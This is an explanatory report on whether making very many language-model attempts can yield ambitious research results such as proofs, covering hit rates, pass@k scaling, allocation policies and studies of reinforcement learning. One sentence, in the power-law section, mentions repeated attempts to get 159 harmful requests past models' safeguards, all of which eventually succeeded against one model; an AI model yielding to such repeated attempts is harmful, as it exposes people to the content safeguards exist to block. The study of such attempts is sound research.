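# Whether generating ideas in large numbers can produce ambitious research results such as novel proofs

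## The claim, the objection and the terms used

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue text. It can propose an approach to a research problem within seconds or minutes and can be asked repeatedly for more, with each proposal costing far less than an hour of a researcher's time. Some people conclude that a large enough set of proposals must contain a good one, even if the average proposal is poor. Others think that for the hardest targets, such as proving a famous conjecture (a mathematical statement that people suspect is true but nobody has proved), even the largest set that any budget allows could contain no good one.

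Both positions appear in a short exchange in 2025, probably in the spring, on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI research. Davey Morse, a start-up founder, had suggested that if models could judge ideas in unfamiliar fields, people could have them generate millions of policy ideas on climate change or pandemics and receive the best few every morning. Someone objected that coming up with good ideas is hard too. In *All of Davey Morse's Comments + Replies*, Morse answered that this hardly matters when ideas can be generated so cheaply, because with thousands of ideas from a mediocre source, "one of them is bound to be promising". Someone replied that this is false for ideas that are "big enough", and pointed out that no language model had yet proved an interesting conjecture.

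The example is out of date, since models have now proved interesting conjectures. The reasoning behind it could still be right for harder targets, and much depends on what "interesting" means. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt sets a low bar for a "mildly interesting" conjecture: someone has stated it in print, at least one person really cared about it, and hopefully someone has spent a few hours on it. The ambitious results discussed in this report are far above that bar.

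### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, Morse's argument needs more than he wrote down:

1. Ideas are cheap. One more costs next to nothing.
2. Each idea has a chance of being good that may be small but is not negligible.
3. The ideas differ enough from one another that the thousandth adds something to the first.
4. Someone, or some program, can recognise a good idea among the bad ones at a bearable cost.

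So, for an affordable sum, one can obtain a good idea and know that one has it.

Morse states that ideas are easy to generate. He only implies, with the word "bound", that each idea has some chance of success, and he never mentions that the ideas must vary. He doubts the premise that good ideas can be recognized, and thinks recognition is the likely bottleneck.

The only point in dispute in the reply about "big enough" ideas is the chance per idea. Morse answered that if a model produced a thousand approaches to a conjecture, nobody would know which one was promising. The two were partly talking past each other, because the objection was about proofs and Morse was talking about approaches. An approach is a sketch, and judging it takes taste and often months of work. A competent reader can check a complete proof line by line, and sometimes a computer can too. Morse's worry about recognition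 therefore applies much more to approaches than to finished proofs.

Another reply argued that thousands of ideas would be too few. In its example, one algorithm strings words together at random and a second picks the most poetic result, but however well the second chooses, the first has probably produced nothing worth picking. The reply also considered hypotheses of the form "X increases or decreases Y by mechanism Z". Ten options for each letter already give a thousand hypotheses, and every further slot with ten options multiplies the total by ten. This too is an objection about the chance that any one idea is good, since good hypotheses become a smaller share of the total as it grows. Morse countered that models do better than random because they have learned something about what a good idea looks like. That is surely true, but the argument depends on how much better they do, which his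 reply leaves open.

The same participant also asked how a model would find out whether a diet of broccoli and peanut butter cures cancer. This objection concerns recognition, because the idea is easy to generate but testing it requires an expensive trial. The earliest complaint in the thread was that good ideas themselves require good judgement. If producing ideas takes judgement as well as sorting them, a model with poor judgement will do both badly, and a better sorter will fix only the sorting. Nobody in the thread questioned variety, although repeating an idea doesn't increase the number of distinct ideas.

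*In defense of the goodness of ideas*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a version of the claim about business ideas: one idea will on average be average, but the best of a million will probably be extremely good, provided that one can pick it out. *Novel Idea Generation in LLMs*, a longer LessWrong post, estimates that a few in every thousand ideas from a model are good and, like Morse, identifies picking them out as the bottleneck. Its author tested this with a small program that had a model propose three solutions to a problem, choose the most interesting, propose three variations on it, and so on for ten rounds. No great idea came out, and the author says the program may never have generated one. The post's own estimate makes this result likely, because ten rounds of three make only thirty ideas. At three good ideas per thousand, thirty independent ideas would include a good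 one less than a tenth of the time. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether the problem was in generating good ideas or in picking them out.

### The terms, with one example

The argument depends on a model being able to give different answers to the same question, which is possible because text generation involves chance. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes new probabilities for the text with that token added. If a proof might open with "Suppose" or with "Let", two runs on the same prompt can start differently, and the rest can differ too because each token depends on the text before it. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens.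 At the lowest temperature, the runs are nearly identical.

Some sceptics infer from this mechanism that a model can only reshuffle what it has read. Goedecke, in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, rejects this inference, arguing that people also get new ideas by recombining old ones. He concedes that, when he wrote, models had produced no notable ideas despite having read so much.

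An example helps explain the remaining terms. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne asserted that the 21-digit number 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is prime, meaning that no whole number except 1 and the number itself divides it evenly. His assertion can be treated as a conjecture. A proof would be a chain of steps ending in Mersenne's statement, with each step following by accepted rules from axioms or from results already proved. A counterexample is a single case that shows a general claim to be false, which here would be any divisor other than 1 and the number itself. Frank Nelson Cole published one in 1903, when he showed that the number equals 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287.

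Now suppose that nobody knew those factors and that someone set a language model to look for one.

An *attempt* is one run of the model on the problem. It can range from a single short answer costing a small fraction of a cent, as it might here, to days of work with many tools, so a count of attempts means little without their size or cost. A number the model proposes is a *candidate* until someone checks it. A *hit* is a candidate that meets the stated standard, which here is dividing 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 evenly.

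The *hit rate* is the probability that one attempt by a given system on a given problem yields a hit. Any composite number has a divisor above 1 that is no larger than its square root. For 2<sup>67</sup> − 1, the square root is about 12.1 billion and there is exactly one such divisor, so a system guessing blindly in that range has a hit rate of about one in 12 billion. A system that uses a little number theory can do better, because every divisor of 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 134. That leaves only about 91 million numbers to choose from, and an ordinary laptop can try them all quickly. A present-day model trained on accounts of Cole's work would probably write down the factors immediately. The problem is the same in all three cases, but the hit rate ranges from one in billions to nearly one, so a hit rate is meaningful only if we specify who or what is making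 the attempts.

A *named target* is one problem fixed in advance, as opposed to any success from a long list. Goedecke finds research systems that couple a model to an automatic checker a bit too much like random search. He remarks that if someone attached a random number generator to a program that tests for primes, nobody would credit the generator with inventing new primes. This is fair as a point about credit, but the setup would certainly produce primes, because roughly one in 46 whole numbers near the size of Mersenne's number is prime. The chance of the same generator producing a divisor of that particular number is one in billions. Much of the disagreement over volume arises because one side is thinking of the first situation and the other of the second.

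Two more terms are useful for reported successes on long lists. *Coverage*, also written as pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is a hit, whether or not anyone can tell which attempt it is. The *denominator* is the number of problems or attempts behind a reported number of successes. Without it, a report of ten solved problems could mean ten out of twenty or ten out of ten thousand.

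A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects candidates, such as a proof checker, a scoring program, another model or a person. Its *false positive rate* is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Exact division is a perfect verifier for divisors, but a ten-digit pocket calculator is useless for checking divisors of Mersenne's number. Dividing that number by anything below its square root gives a quotient of at least eleven digits, so the display has no room for a fraction and every wrong candidate looks right.

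Proofs need a different sort of verifier. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a statement and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step against fixed logical rules. The computer rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. *Formalisation* means translating ordinary mathematics into such a language. The check applies only to the statement as written in Lean, so someone still has to make sure that it is the statement people cared about. Passing the check also doesn't show that the theorem is worth having. From here on, an *ambitious result* means one that experts would publish in a leading journal and that serious earlier attempts had failed to produce.

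### Older and fuller versions

The argument is much older than language models. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as blind variation and selective retention: the thinker produces many "thought trials" without knowing which will work, and keeps those that pass some test. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, traces the idea further back, to Alexander Bain in 1855 among others, and corrects a common misreading for which he takes part of the blame. Blind does not mean random. Thomas Edison, looking for a lamp filament, needed a material that met several requirements at once, and could not be sure of a filament until he had tested it. Simonton turns this into a formula. Let p be the probability that an idea comes to the person at once, u its eventual usefulness, and v how far the person already knew that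 usefulness, each between 0 and 1. The idea's creativity is then

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

With p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5, the score is about 0.41. An idea that was certain to come first (p = 1) scores zero however useful it is, and so does one whose usefulness the thinker fully knew beforehand. High scores are rare, so the theory needs a selection stage.

Simonton also once proposed an "equal-odds rule", on which the ratio of a creator's successes to attempts has no correlation with how much the creator produces. This would support the volume argument, since producing more would not lower quality. But he reached the rule by moving from passing thoughts, which were Campbell's subject, to finished works. He now calls that step misleading, and several studies have challenged the rule, so it is a weak basis for claims about machines. Gabora (2013) makes a more basic objection to the theory.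 She argues that each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the criteria by which he judged the next, so the sketches never formed a pool from which he could select. If she is right about how such work goes, a thousand separate attempts are a poor imitation of it, because nothing learned in one carries over to the next.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, proposed a version for language models that tries to carry something over from one attempt to the next. *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) starts with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's question of why models with so much knowledge and tens of millions of serious users had apparently never produced a major unexpected insight. Branwen suggests this is because the models don't learn from experience after training ends and do no thinking between requests, whereas people keep thinking in the shower or in their sleep.

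Branwen's remedy is a loop that runs in the background. A program draws two items at random from a store of facts and prompts a generator model to find a deep and non-obvious connection between them, such as an analogy or a research question. A critic model then scores the result from 1 to 10 on novelty, coherence and usefulness. Results that pass go back into the store, where later rounds can combine them with other items. He thinks pairs are enough because a useful combination of three ideas can arise in two steps, as long as one of the pairs was interesting enough to keep. The supply of pairs is also hard to exhaust, since a store of a million items contains about 500 billion of them and each new item adds another million.

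Of the four premises, Branwen concedes much of the one about the chance per idea, since he expects almost all combinations to be useless. He proposes generating them anyway and calls the added expense the "daydreaming tax". He guesses that it could be up to twenty times the ordinary cost of using a model, and also considers a guess of a hundred times. Random pairing supplies the variety. The critic has to recognise the good ideas, and Branwen relies on judging being easier than creating, as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. He also warns that the search will keep some bad ideas that the critic wrongly approves, and wonders whether outside reviewers should check results before they enter the store. The essay offers sample prompts but no experiment, so it describes a design whose hit rate nobody had measured.

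It is also less ambitious than what Morse's critics were asking about, because the loop has no specific target. The loop would succeed if it produced anything valuable from anywhere in its store, and Branwen suggests that the most valuable connections may be the ones nobody would have known to ask for. A mathematician who wants to settle one particular conjecture could run such a loop for years and collect many interesting remarks without getting any closer to a proof.

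## How the chance of success grows with the number of attempts

The simplest case to calculate is a mathematician who wants one particular conjecture settled. Suppose that a system has a hit rate of p on her conjecture. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of another, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. In every other case there is at least one hit, so the chance of a hit is

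1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

With a hit rate of one in 1,000, ten attempts give about a 1% chance of at least one hit. A thousand attempts give a 63% chance, because they produce one hit on average but sometimes produce two or three and often none. If p is the hit rate, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. For a 95% chance of success, this must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p attempts. That is about 3,000 attempts at a hit rate of one in 1,000, and about 3 million at one in a million.

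Separate runs of one model on one prompt are independent because nothing passes from one run to the next. They remain independent even if the model makes the same mistake in nine runs out of ten, which only lowers p, the chance that a single run succeeds. If later attempts can read earlier ones, the attempts are no longer independent, and the chance of success can rise or fall.

The cost of a 95% chance of success depends on both the hit rate and the price of an attempt. The table uses prices of one cent, which buys a short answer, and $300, Epoch AI's default budget per problem when it tests models on open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

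| Hit rate | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost at 1 cent each | Cost at $300 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | $30 | $900,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | $30,000 | $900 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 3 billion | $30 million | $900 billion |

So the low price of ideas has to be weighed against their hit rate. The average cost of a first hit is the price of an attempt divided by the hit rate, and a 95% chance of at least one hit costs about three times that. A system that charges a hundred times as much per attempt is the better buy if its hit rate is more than a hundred times as high. The one-cent column is also misleading for hard problems, because a one-cent answer is unlikely to have the same hit rate as a $300 run on the same conjecture, and a one-paragraph answer has no chance of giving a proof that needs thirty pages.

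### What a run of failures shows

Nobody knows the hit rate p for an open conjecture, and usually the only evidence is a record of failed attempts. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So after n attempts without a hit, we can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A hundred failed attempts rule out success rates above 3%, but the rate could still be one in 1,000, one in a billion or zero. Showing that it is below one in a million would take 3 million failures. That many attempts would very probably produce a proof if the rate were one in a million, so showing by trial that a target is hopeless takes a very large number of attempts.

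Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) tested GPT-5, then a leading model from OpenAI, on 290 problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its author ran GPT-5 32 times on each problem. He then drew ten problems at random from those that no run of any model had solved, and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed, which by the rule of three puts the average success rate on those ten problems below about 0.3%.

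Epoch AI acknowledges that this can't distinguish a small success rate from zero, and illustrates why with a crude model. If a problem takes ten steps and GPT-5 gets each right half the time, each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and it takes about 709 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. If all ten problems were like that, 1,000 new attempts would all fail about 38% of the time.

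A few attempts give only a very rough estimate of the success rate, even when one succeeds. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes eleven independent attempts at a problem in arithmetic algebraic geometry whose answer is an exact large integer reached in seven conceptual steps. One attempt got the right answer. The estimated success rate is therefore 9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 41%.

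The same step model gives a rough idea of how quickly hit rates fall as problems get longer. One success in eleven over seven steps corresponds to getting each step right about 71% of the time. At that reliability, a seventy-step problem would be solved once in 26 billion attempts. At 90% per step, it would be solved once in 1,600. Real attempts can recover from errors, so these numbers shouldn't be taken literally. Still, if long proofs behave at all like this, a modestly better model would help more than any feasible number of extra attempts from the old one.

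### Problems of unequal difficulty

Most published evidence on repeated attempts comes from collections of problems. When hit rates vary between problems, putting the average into the formula overstates coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. Suppose half the problems have a hit rate of one in two and the other half one in 1,000. The average is about 25%, and for that rate the formula gives 94% after ten attempts. The true coverage after ten attempts on each problem is about 50%, because nearly all the easy problems have been solved but only about 1% of the hard ones. Coverage of 95% would take about 2,300 attempts on each hard problem.

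The study that made this subject popular is now mainly of historical interest, since its models are several generations old. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had small and medium-sized models attempt the same problems again and again, with the same prompt and no memory of earlier attempts. They used five tasks:

- 128 grade-school word problems from a set called GSM8K
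- 128 harder ones from a set called MATH
- 130 problems for which the model had to write a proof in Lean
- programming-contest problems from a set called CodeContests
- SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues from the code-sharing site GitHub

The researchers generated 10,000 attempts per problem on the first four tasks, mostly with two Llama models. On the software issues, where each attempt was a whole session of searching and editing code, they generated 250 per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

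Coverage rose on every task. On the software issues, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming contests, and the even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Some of Pythia-160M's gain is probably luck, because many of the answers are short numbers that a model can guess in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues found sound reasoning in over 90% of the 105 correct answers they read from a Llama model on the grade-school problems, but that model is far stronger than Pythia-160M.

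Five attempts per software issue from the DeepSeek model, at 0.72 cents each, solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while one attempt per issue from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 17 cents, solved 26.7% for $51. When two Llama models were compared using equal computing effort, the better choice depended on the task. The smaller model had higher coverage on MATH, but the larger one almost always had higher coverage on the programming contests.

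Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage c was often roughly a × k<sup>b</sup>, where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted to each model and task. Since b is negative, the shortfall from full coverage shrinks as a power of k, which is much slower than the formula for a single problem would suggest. On a single problem with a hit rate of one in 100, every 69 further attempts halve the chance of having no hit, whereas under a power law each halving takes several times as many attempts in total as the one before.

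In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference. They reanalyzed the stored results one problem at a time, using Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and several commercial models on 159 harmful requests that testers had repeatedly tried to get past the models' safeguards. On every problem, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The slower decline appeared only in the average, because of the problems with hit rates close to zero.

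The derivation is short. Let f(p) describe how common each hit rate is in the collection, and suppose that for small p it behaves like c × p<sup>α−1</sup>, where c (from here on a constant, not coverage) and α are both positive. At α = 1, very small hit rates are as common as slightly larger ones. Below 1, problems crowd towards zero. After k attempts at every problem, the unsolved share is

∫ (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> f(p) dp, taken from 0 to 1.

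For large k, the factor (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> is close to e<sup>−kp</sup>. That is almost 1 when p is far below 1/k and almost 0 when p is far above it, so practically everything still unsolved has a hit rate around 1/k or lower. In that region c × p<sup>α−1</sup> can stand in for f(p). Writing z for kp then turns the integral into

c × k<sup>−α</sup> × ∫ e<sup>−z</sup> z<sup>α−1</sup> dz, taken from 0 to infinity.

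The remaining integral is a fixed number, Γ(α), so the unsolved share is about cΓ(α)k<sup>−α</sup>. Halving that share takes 2<sup>1/α</sup> times as many attempts, which is twice as many at α = 1 and about ten times as many at α = 0.3. If 1,000 attempts per problem leave 40% unsolved at α = 0.3, reaching 20% takes about 10,000 per problem and reaching 10% takes about 100,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions hit rates near zero must have this distribution wherever coverage follows such a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adapts their proof to collections with far fewer very hard problems, where hit rates near zero are extremely rare, and shows that the unsolved share then falls faster than any power of k. One model in the data on harmful requests, Llama 3 8B, behaved that way. Every request got through within the number of tries allowed,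 so no very hard requests were left to slow the average down.

### Problems with no chance at all

Some problems may have a hit rate of exactly zero for a given system. If they make up a share s of the collection, coverage cannot exceed 1 − s, no matter how many attempts the system makes.

One such problem was included by accident in the grade-school questions of Brown and colleagues. The larger Llama model reached the listed answer at least once on every question except one, where the listed answer was wrong and the model failed to match it in 10,000 attempts. Every Pythia model scored zero on the whole set of programming-contest problems after 10,000 attempts at each, possibly because Pythia was trained on less code. Those failures put the hit rate on any one of the problems below about three in 10,000. The rate may not have been exactly zero, but in practice the difference hardly matters.

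It is hard to tell whether success rates are approaching a ceiling or still rising very slowly. In Epoch AI's runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, the model solved 29% of the problems with one attempt, 39% with four, 45% with sixteen and 46% with thirty-two. Under a pure power law, each doubling of attempts would solve the same fraction of the remaining problems. Here the first doubling solved about 8% of them and the last about 2.5%, which looks more like the approach to a ceiling. Epoch AI guessed that the ceiling was below 50%, but acknowledged that a curve that keeps rising ever more slowly would also fit. Any such ceiling would apply only to that model with that set of tools. At the time of the test, the pooled runs of all available models had already solved 57% of the problems. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool that could search the web, had solved 14 problems that no other system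 had.

The same arithmetic applies to a single conjecture of unknown difficulty. Suppose the mathematician thinks the system's hit rate on her conjecture is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or zero. Her chance of a proof then rises towards 50% with more attempts but never exceeds it. After 3,000 failures, she should put the probability that the rate is one in 1,000 at only about 5%, so she has little reason left to pay for another thousand attempts.

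### Forecasting from a few attempts

Running 10,000 attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict coverage from a few dozen. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed first estimating how hit rates are distributed across problems, then calculating the coverage curve from that distribution. On artificial data, this method estimated the curve's exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly.

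Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found faults in both methods. Direct curve-fitting sometimes predicted coverage above 100%. One reason is that a power law holds only for large k, so a fit to the early part of the curve can pick up a pattern that later disappears. The method of Schaeffer and colleagues estimated hit rates near zero for too many problems and so predicted too little coverage. Kazdan's group assumed instead that hit rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and chose the curve that made the observed numbers of hits most likely. They also directed most attempts to the problems with the fewest hits so far, because the hard problems determine coverage at large k. Their forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts, checked against stored sets of 10,000 attempts per problem, were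 more accurate than those of the earlier methods.

Kazdan and colleagues give solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, as an example of what one might want to predict. But they acknowledge that their data couldn't resolve hit rates below one in 10,000, and the models they studied would very likely have a much lower hit rate on a Millennium Problem.

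A better fitting method also cannot remove all the uncertainty in predicting the results of many attempts from a few. A problem with a hit rate of one in 300 will usually show no hit in 16 attempts, just like an impossible one, yet 1,000 attempts will very probably solve it. Suppose that half the problems in a collection remain unsolved after 16 attempts each. If those are all impossible, more attempts will solve none of them. If instead every problem in the collection has the same hit rate, about 4%, then 1,000 attempts at each will leave practically none unsolved. Counting how many problems had one hit, two hits and so on narrows the range of possible results, but usually not to a single value.

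Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that results from n attempts per problem generally can't determine coverage at any k above n, even with unlimited problems. They then measured the size of this effect using the stored results of Brown's group. With 16 attempts per problem, and with sampling noise removed, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts remained uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, depending on the model and task. With 64 attempts, the range for the mathematics problems became quite narrow, so short extrapolations can work well. Singh and Singh don't reject forecasting, but any forecast beyond n rests on an assumption about how hit rates are distributed near zero. A forecast for an open conjecture would depend almost entirely on that assumption.

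### One target or a long list

A person could make 1,000 attempts at one problem or try 1,000 problems once each. If every attempt at every problem had a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63% either way. Trying many problems has an advantage because some problems are more likely to be solved than others.

Suppose that ten of the 1,000 problems have a hit rate of one in ten, the other 990 have a hit rate of zero, and nobody knows which ten are solvable. The average is still one in 1,000. Trying each problem once gives a 65% chance of at least one hit. Making all 1,000 attempts on one problem chosen in advance gives only about a 1% chance, because 99% of the problems have a hit rate of zero. A success somewhere on the list is therefore weak evidence about any particular problem on it, even when the number of attempts is known.

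*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies for dividing a limited number of attempts among a list of problems. Both assume that something can recognise a successful attempt. The stubborn policy works on one problem until it is solved and then moves to the next. The paper's alternative, Reset-and-Discard, makes one attempt at each problem in turn, drops the solved ones, and repeats with the rest. In the paper's illustration, with eight problems and 120 attempts, the stubborn policy gets stuck on the third problem and never reaches the other five.

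Going round the problems works better than staying with each one until it is solved, because each failure is evidence that a problem is hard. If hit rates near zero follow the p<sup>α−1</sup> pattern, the problems still unsolved after n rounds have an average hit rate of about α/n. At α = 0.3, that is 0.3% after a hundred rounds, so an attempt at a fresh problem is more likely to succeed than another attempt at one of these. Meir and colleagues prove that moving on after every failure is the best policy for any distribution of difficulty, as long as attempts are independent and nobody knows in advance which problems are easy. When α is below 1, the number of problems solved under the stubborn policy grows only as the number of attempts to the power α. At α = 0.3, ten times as many attempts solve about twice as many problems under that policy, but ten times as many under Reset-and-Discard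 with an endless supply of new problems.

They tested this by replaying stored attempts in different orders. On 164 short programming problems, the small Llama model's exponent was 0.34. With 164 attempts in total, it solved about 9% of the problems under the stubborn policy and 64% under Reset-and-Discard. On 266 of the software issues from Brown's group, the exponent was 0.12, which means that halving the unsolved share takes over 300 times as many attempts. Solving a tenth of these issues took 6,448 attempts under the stubborn policy and 182 under Reset-and-Discard. Across the targets they tried, Reset-and-Discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. Part of that reduction comes from the weak baseline, since few people would spend thousands of attempts on one issue before looking at the next.

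The extra problems that Reset-and-Discard solves are the easier ones. On the software issues, it took 87 attempts to go from 5% solved to 10%, and 386 to go from 20% to 25%, or roughly 7 attempts per additional issue early on and 29 later. The policy reaches the easy problems sooner but doesn't make any problem easier, so on a finite list both policies end up with the same coverage if the budget is large enough.

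At $300 per attempt and α = 0.3, each new hit costs about $100,000 in the hundredth round and about $1 million in the thousandth. Someone who only wants to solve many problems can switch to a new list long before that, but a mathematician interested in one conjecture can't. If her conjecture is on the list, it gets one attempt per round like every other problem, and after a hundred failed rounds she can conclude only that its hit rate is probably below 3%.

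## Whether the hit rate for ambitious results is close to zero

People who think the hit rate for ambitious results is close to zero usually argue from the structure of proofs or from how models learn, because failed attempts alone can hardly show that a conjecture is beyond a model. Since September 2026 there has also been direct evidence, from a test on 68 open conjectures that a specialist picked for their interest and difficulty.

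### Ten steps at one in ten

Probably the best argument for a near-zero hit rate is that many important proofs are long, and the cost of finding a proof by repeated attempts grows with its length faster than any budget. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a model has a one in ten chance of getting each step right. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 10 billion. The first success would cost $100 million on average at one cent per attempt, or $3 trillion at $300 per attempt. Two more steps would multiply either cost by a hundred.

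The main reply is that if something can check each step before the model starts on the next, the model can retry a failed step without losing the earlier ones. With the same numbers, each step takes ten tries on average, so ten steps take about 100, and 155 tries are enough about 95% of the time. For s steps that each succeed with probability q, the average falls from 1/q<sup>s</sup> attempts at the whole proof to s/q tries at single steps.

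The number of tries depends heavily on how often steps can be checked. If a check is possible only after every second step, the model has to get two steps right together, which happens once in 100 tries, so the five pairs take about 500 tries. With a check only after every fifth step, the proof takes about 200,000 tries. The longest stretch without a check therefore accounts for most of the tries.

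Even a poor check helps a great deal. Suppose it accepts every right step and one in ten wrong steps. Slightly more than half of the accepted steps are then right, so a chain of ten accepted steps is entirely right about once in 600 times. Each chain takes about 53 tries, so a correct proof takes about 32,000. That is still feasible if a final check can pick out the correct chain.

Mathematics offers some checks of this sort. A lemma is a smaller statement that a mathematician proves on the way to the main one, and Lean can confirm its proof immediately. A computer can also test a proposed lemma on thousands of cases, and one counterexample is enough to discard it. But these checks only concern whether a lemma is true. A true lemma may be useless for the main proof, and often nobody can tell until the rest of that proof exists. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper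 on the 68 conjectures, cite Litt's remark that finding the statements of the crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

Reductions are especially hard to judge. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from another statement, but that statement may be no easier to prove. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, each of which it had given at least a 50% chance of resolving. It resolved nine. Its high estimates often rested on a plausible reduction that it treated as a full proof. It had rated one conjecture at 90%, but got only as far as a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. The ratings did carry some information, since a resolved conjecture had a higher rating than an unresolved one about 71% of the time. A model's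 own ratings of what is promising may therefore be a weak check of the kind described above, though Khaitan and colleagues tested them on whole problems rather than single steps.

So the probabilities still multiply across choices of strategy, which can be tested only by whether the whole proof works. How much this lowers the hit rate depends on how many such choices a proof needs and how likely the model is to make each one well, and nobody knows either number for an open conjecture. The multiplication also gives the chance of finding only one particular proof. If a hundred different proofs exist, each as hard to find as the first, the hit rate is about a hundred times higher.

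### Ideas far from the training data

A second argument for a hit rate near zero is that an idea unlike anything in a language model's training data may be almost as improbable for the model as for a program that draws tokens uniformly at random. The model gives almost any text some probability, so its hit rate on a conjecture with a proof is rarely exactly zero. But that means little in practice, because even the random program would find a correct solution after an astronomical number of tries, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) remark in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

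One part of this question is whether reinforcement learning teaches models new ways of reasoning, as many people believed. Developers first train a *base model* to continue text. Many then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful outputs more likely. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using up to about 1,024 attempts per problem.

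The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then had higher coverage on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, the larger base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered coverage at 256 attempts. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, the trained model solved almost none that the base model couldn't.

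Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the grade-school problems that the models rarely solved, and found at least one sound derivation from the base model for 24 of 25. The trained models' answers had also become too alike, but that explains only part of the gap, because raising the temperature to restore the variation did not fully close it. Distillation, which means training a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise coverage throughout.

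If this holds generally, reinforcement learning makes a model quicker at what it could already do and may lower its hit rate on the problems it solved least often. Curriculum training, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones, could avoid this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes that claim in its title, contrary to Yue and colleagues. The order of the problems plausibly matters because training needs some successes to reinforce. In some of the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the model gave eight answers per problem in each round of training. On a problem with a hit rate of one in 1,000, all eight fail more than 99% of the time. Practice on easier problems could first raise the hit rate enough for successes to appear.

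The evidence from Yue and colleagues is careful, but it comes from small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they leave open whether a model given much more training would eventually overtake its base model. They also compare each model only with its own earlier state, while a new generation of models often has a new base model with different limits.

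More recent results suggest that it is hard to say what counts as "far from the training data". GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solved Erdős problem 1196 in about 80 minutes, and the mathematician Terence Tao said the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between the anatomy of integers, which concerns how whole numbers factorise, and the theory of Markov processes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* quotes him saying the connection could matter well beyond the problem itself. Both fields were in the literature, but apparently nobody had connected them in this way.

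In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's belief that a roughly grid-like arrangement of points gives the most pairs at one fixed distance. Thomas Bloom, the University of Manchester mathematician who runs erdosproblems.com, had counted this among his top ten Erdős problems and expected a solution to be a long way off. He gave a similar account of this harder case in *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*, telling The Indian Express that mathematicians now know their own fields deeply but not widely, so they can all miss a technique from elsewhere.

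An ambitious result can therefore consist of familiar pieces, and a model may give each piece a reasonable probability even though nobody has written down the combination. These cases don't show that a model can find an idea that isn't made of familiar pieces. It is also hard to say which results would need such an idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts can take a long time to decide how new a proof is.

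### A test on 68 open conjectures

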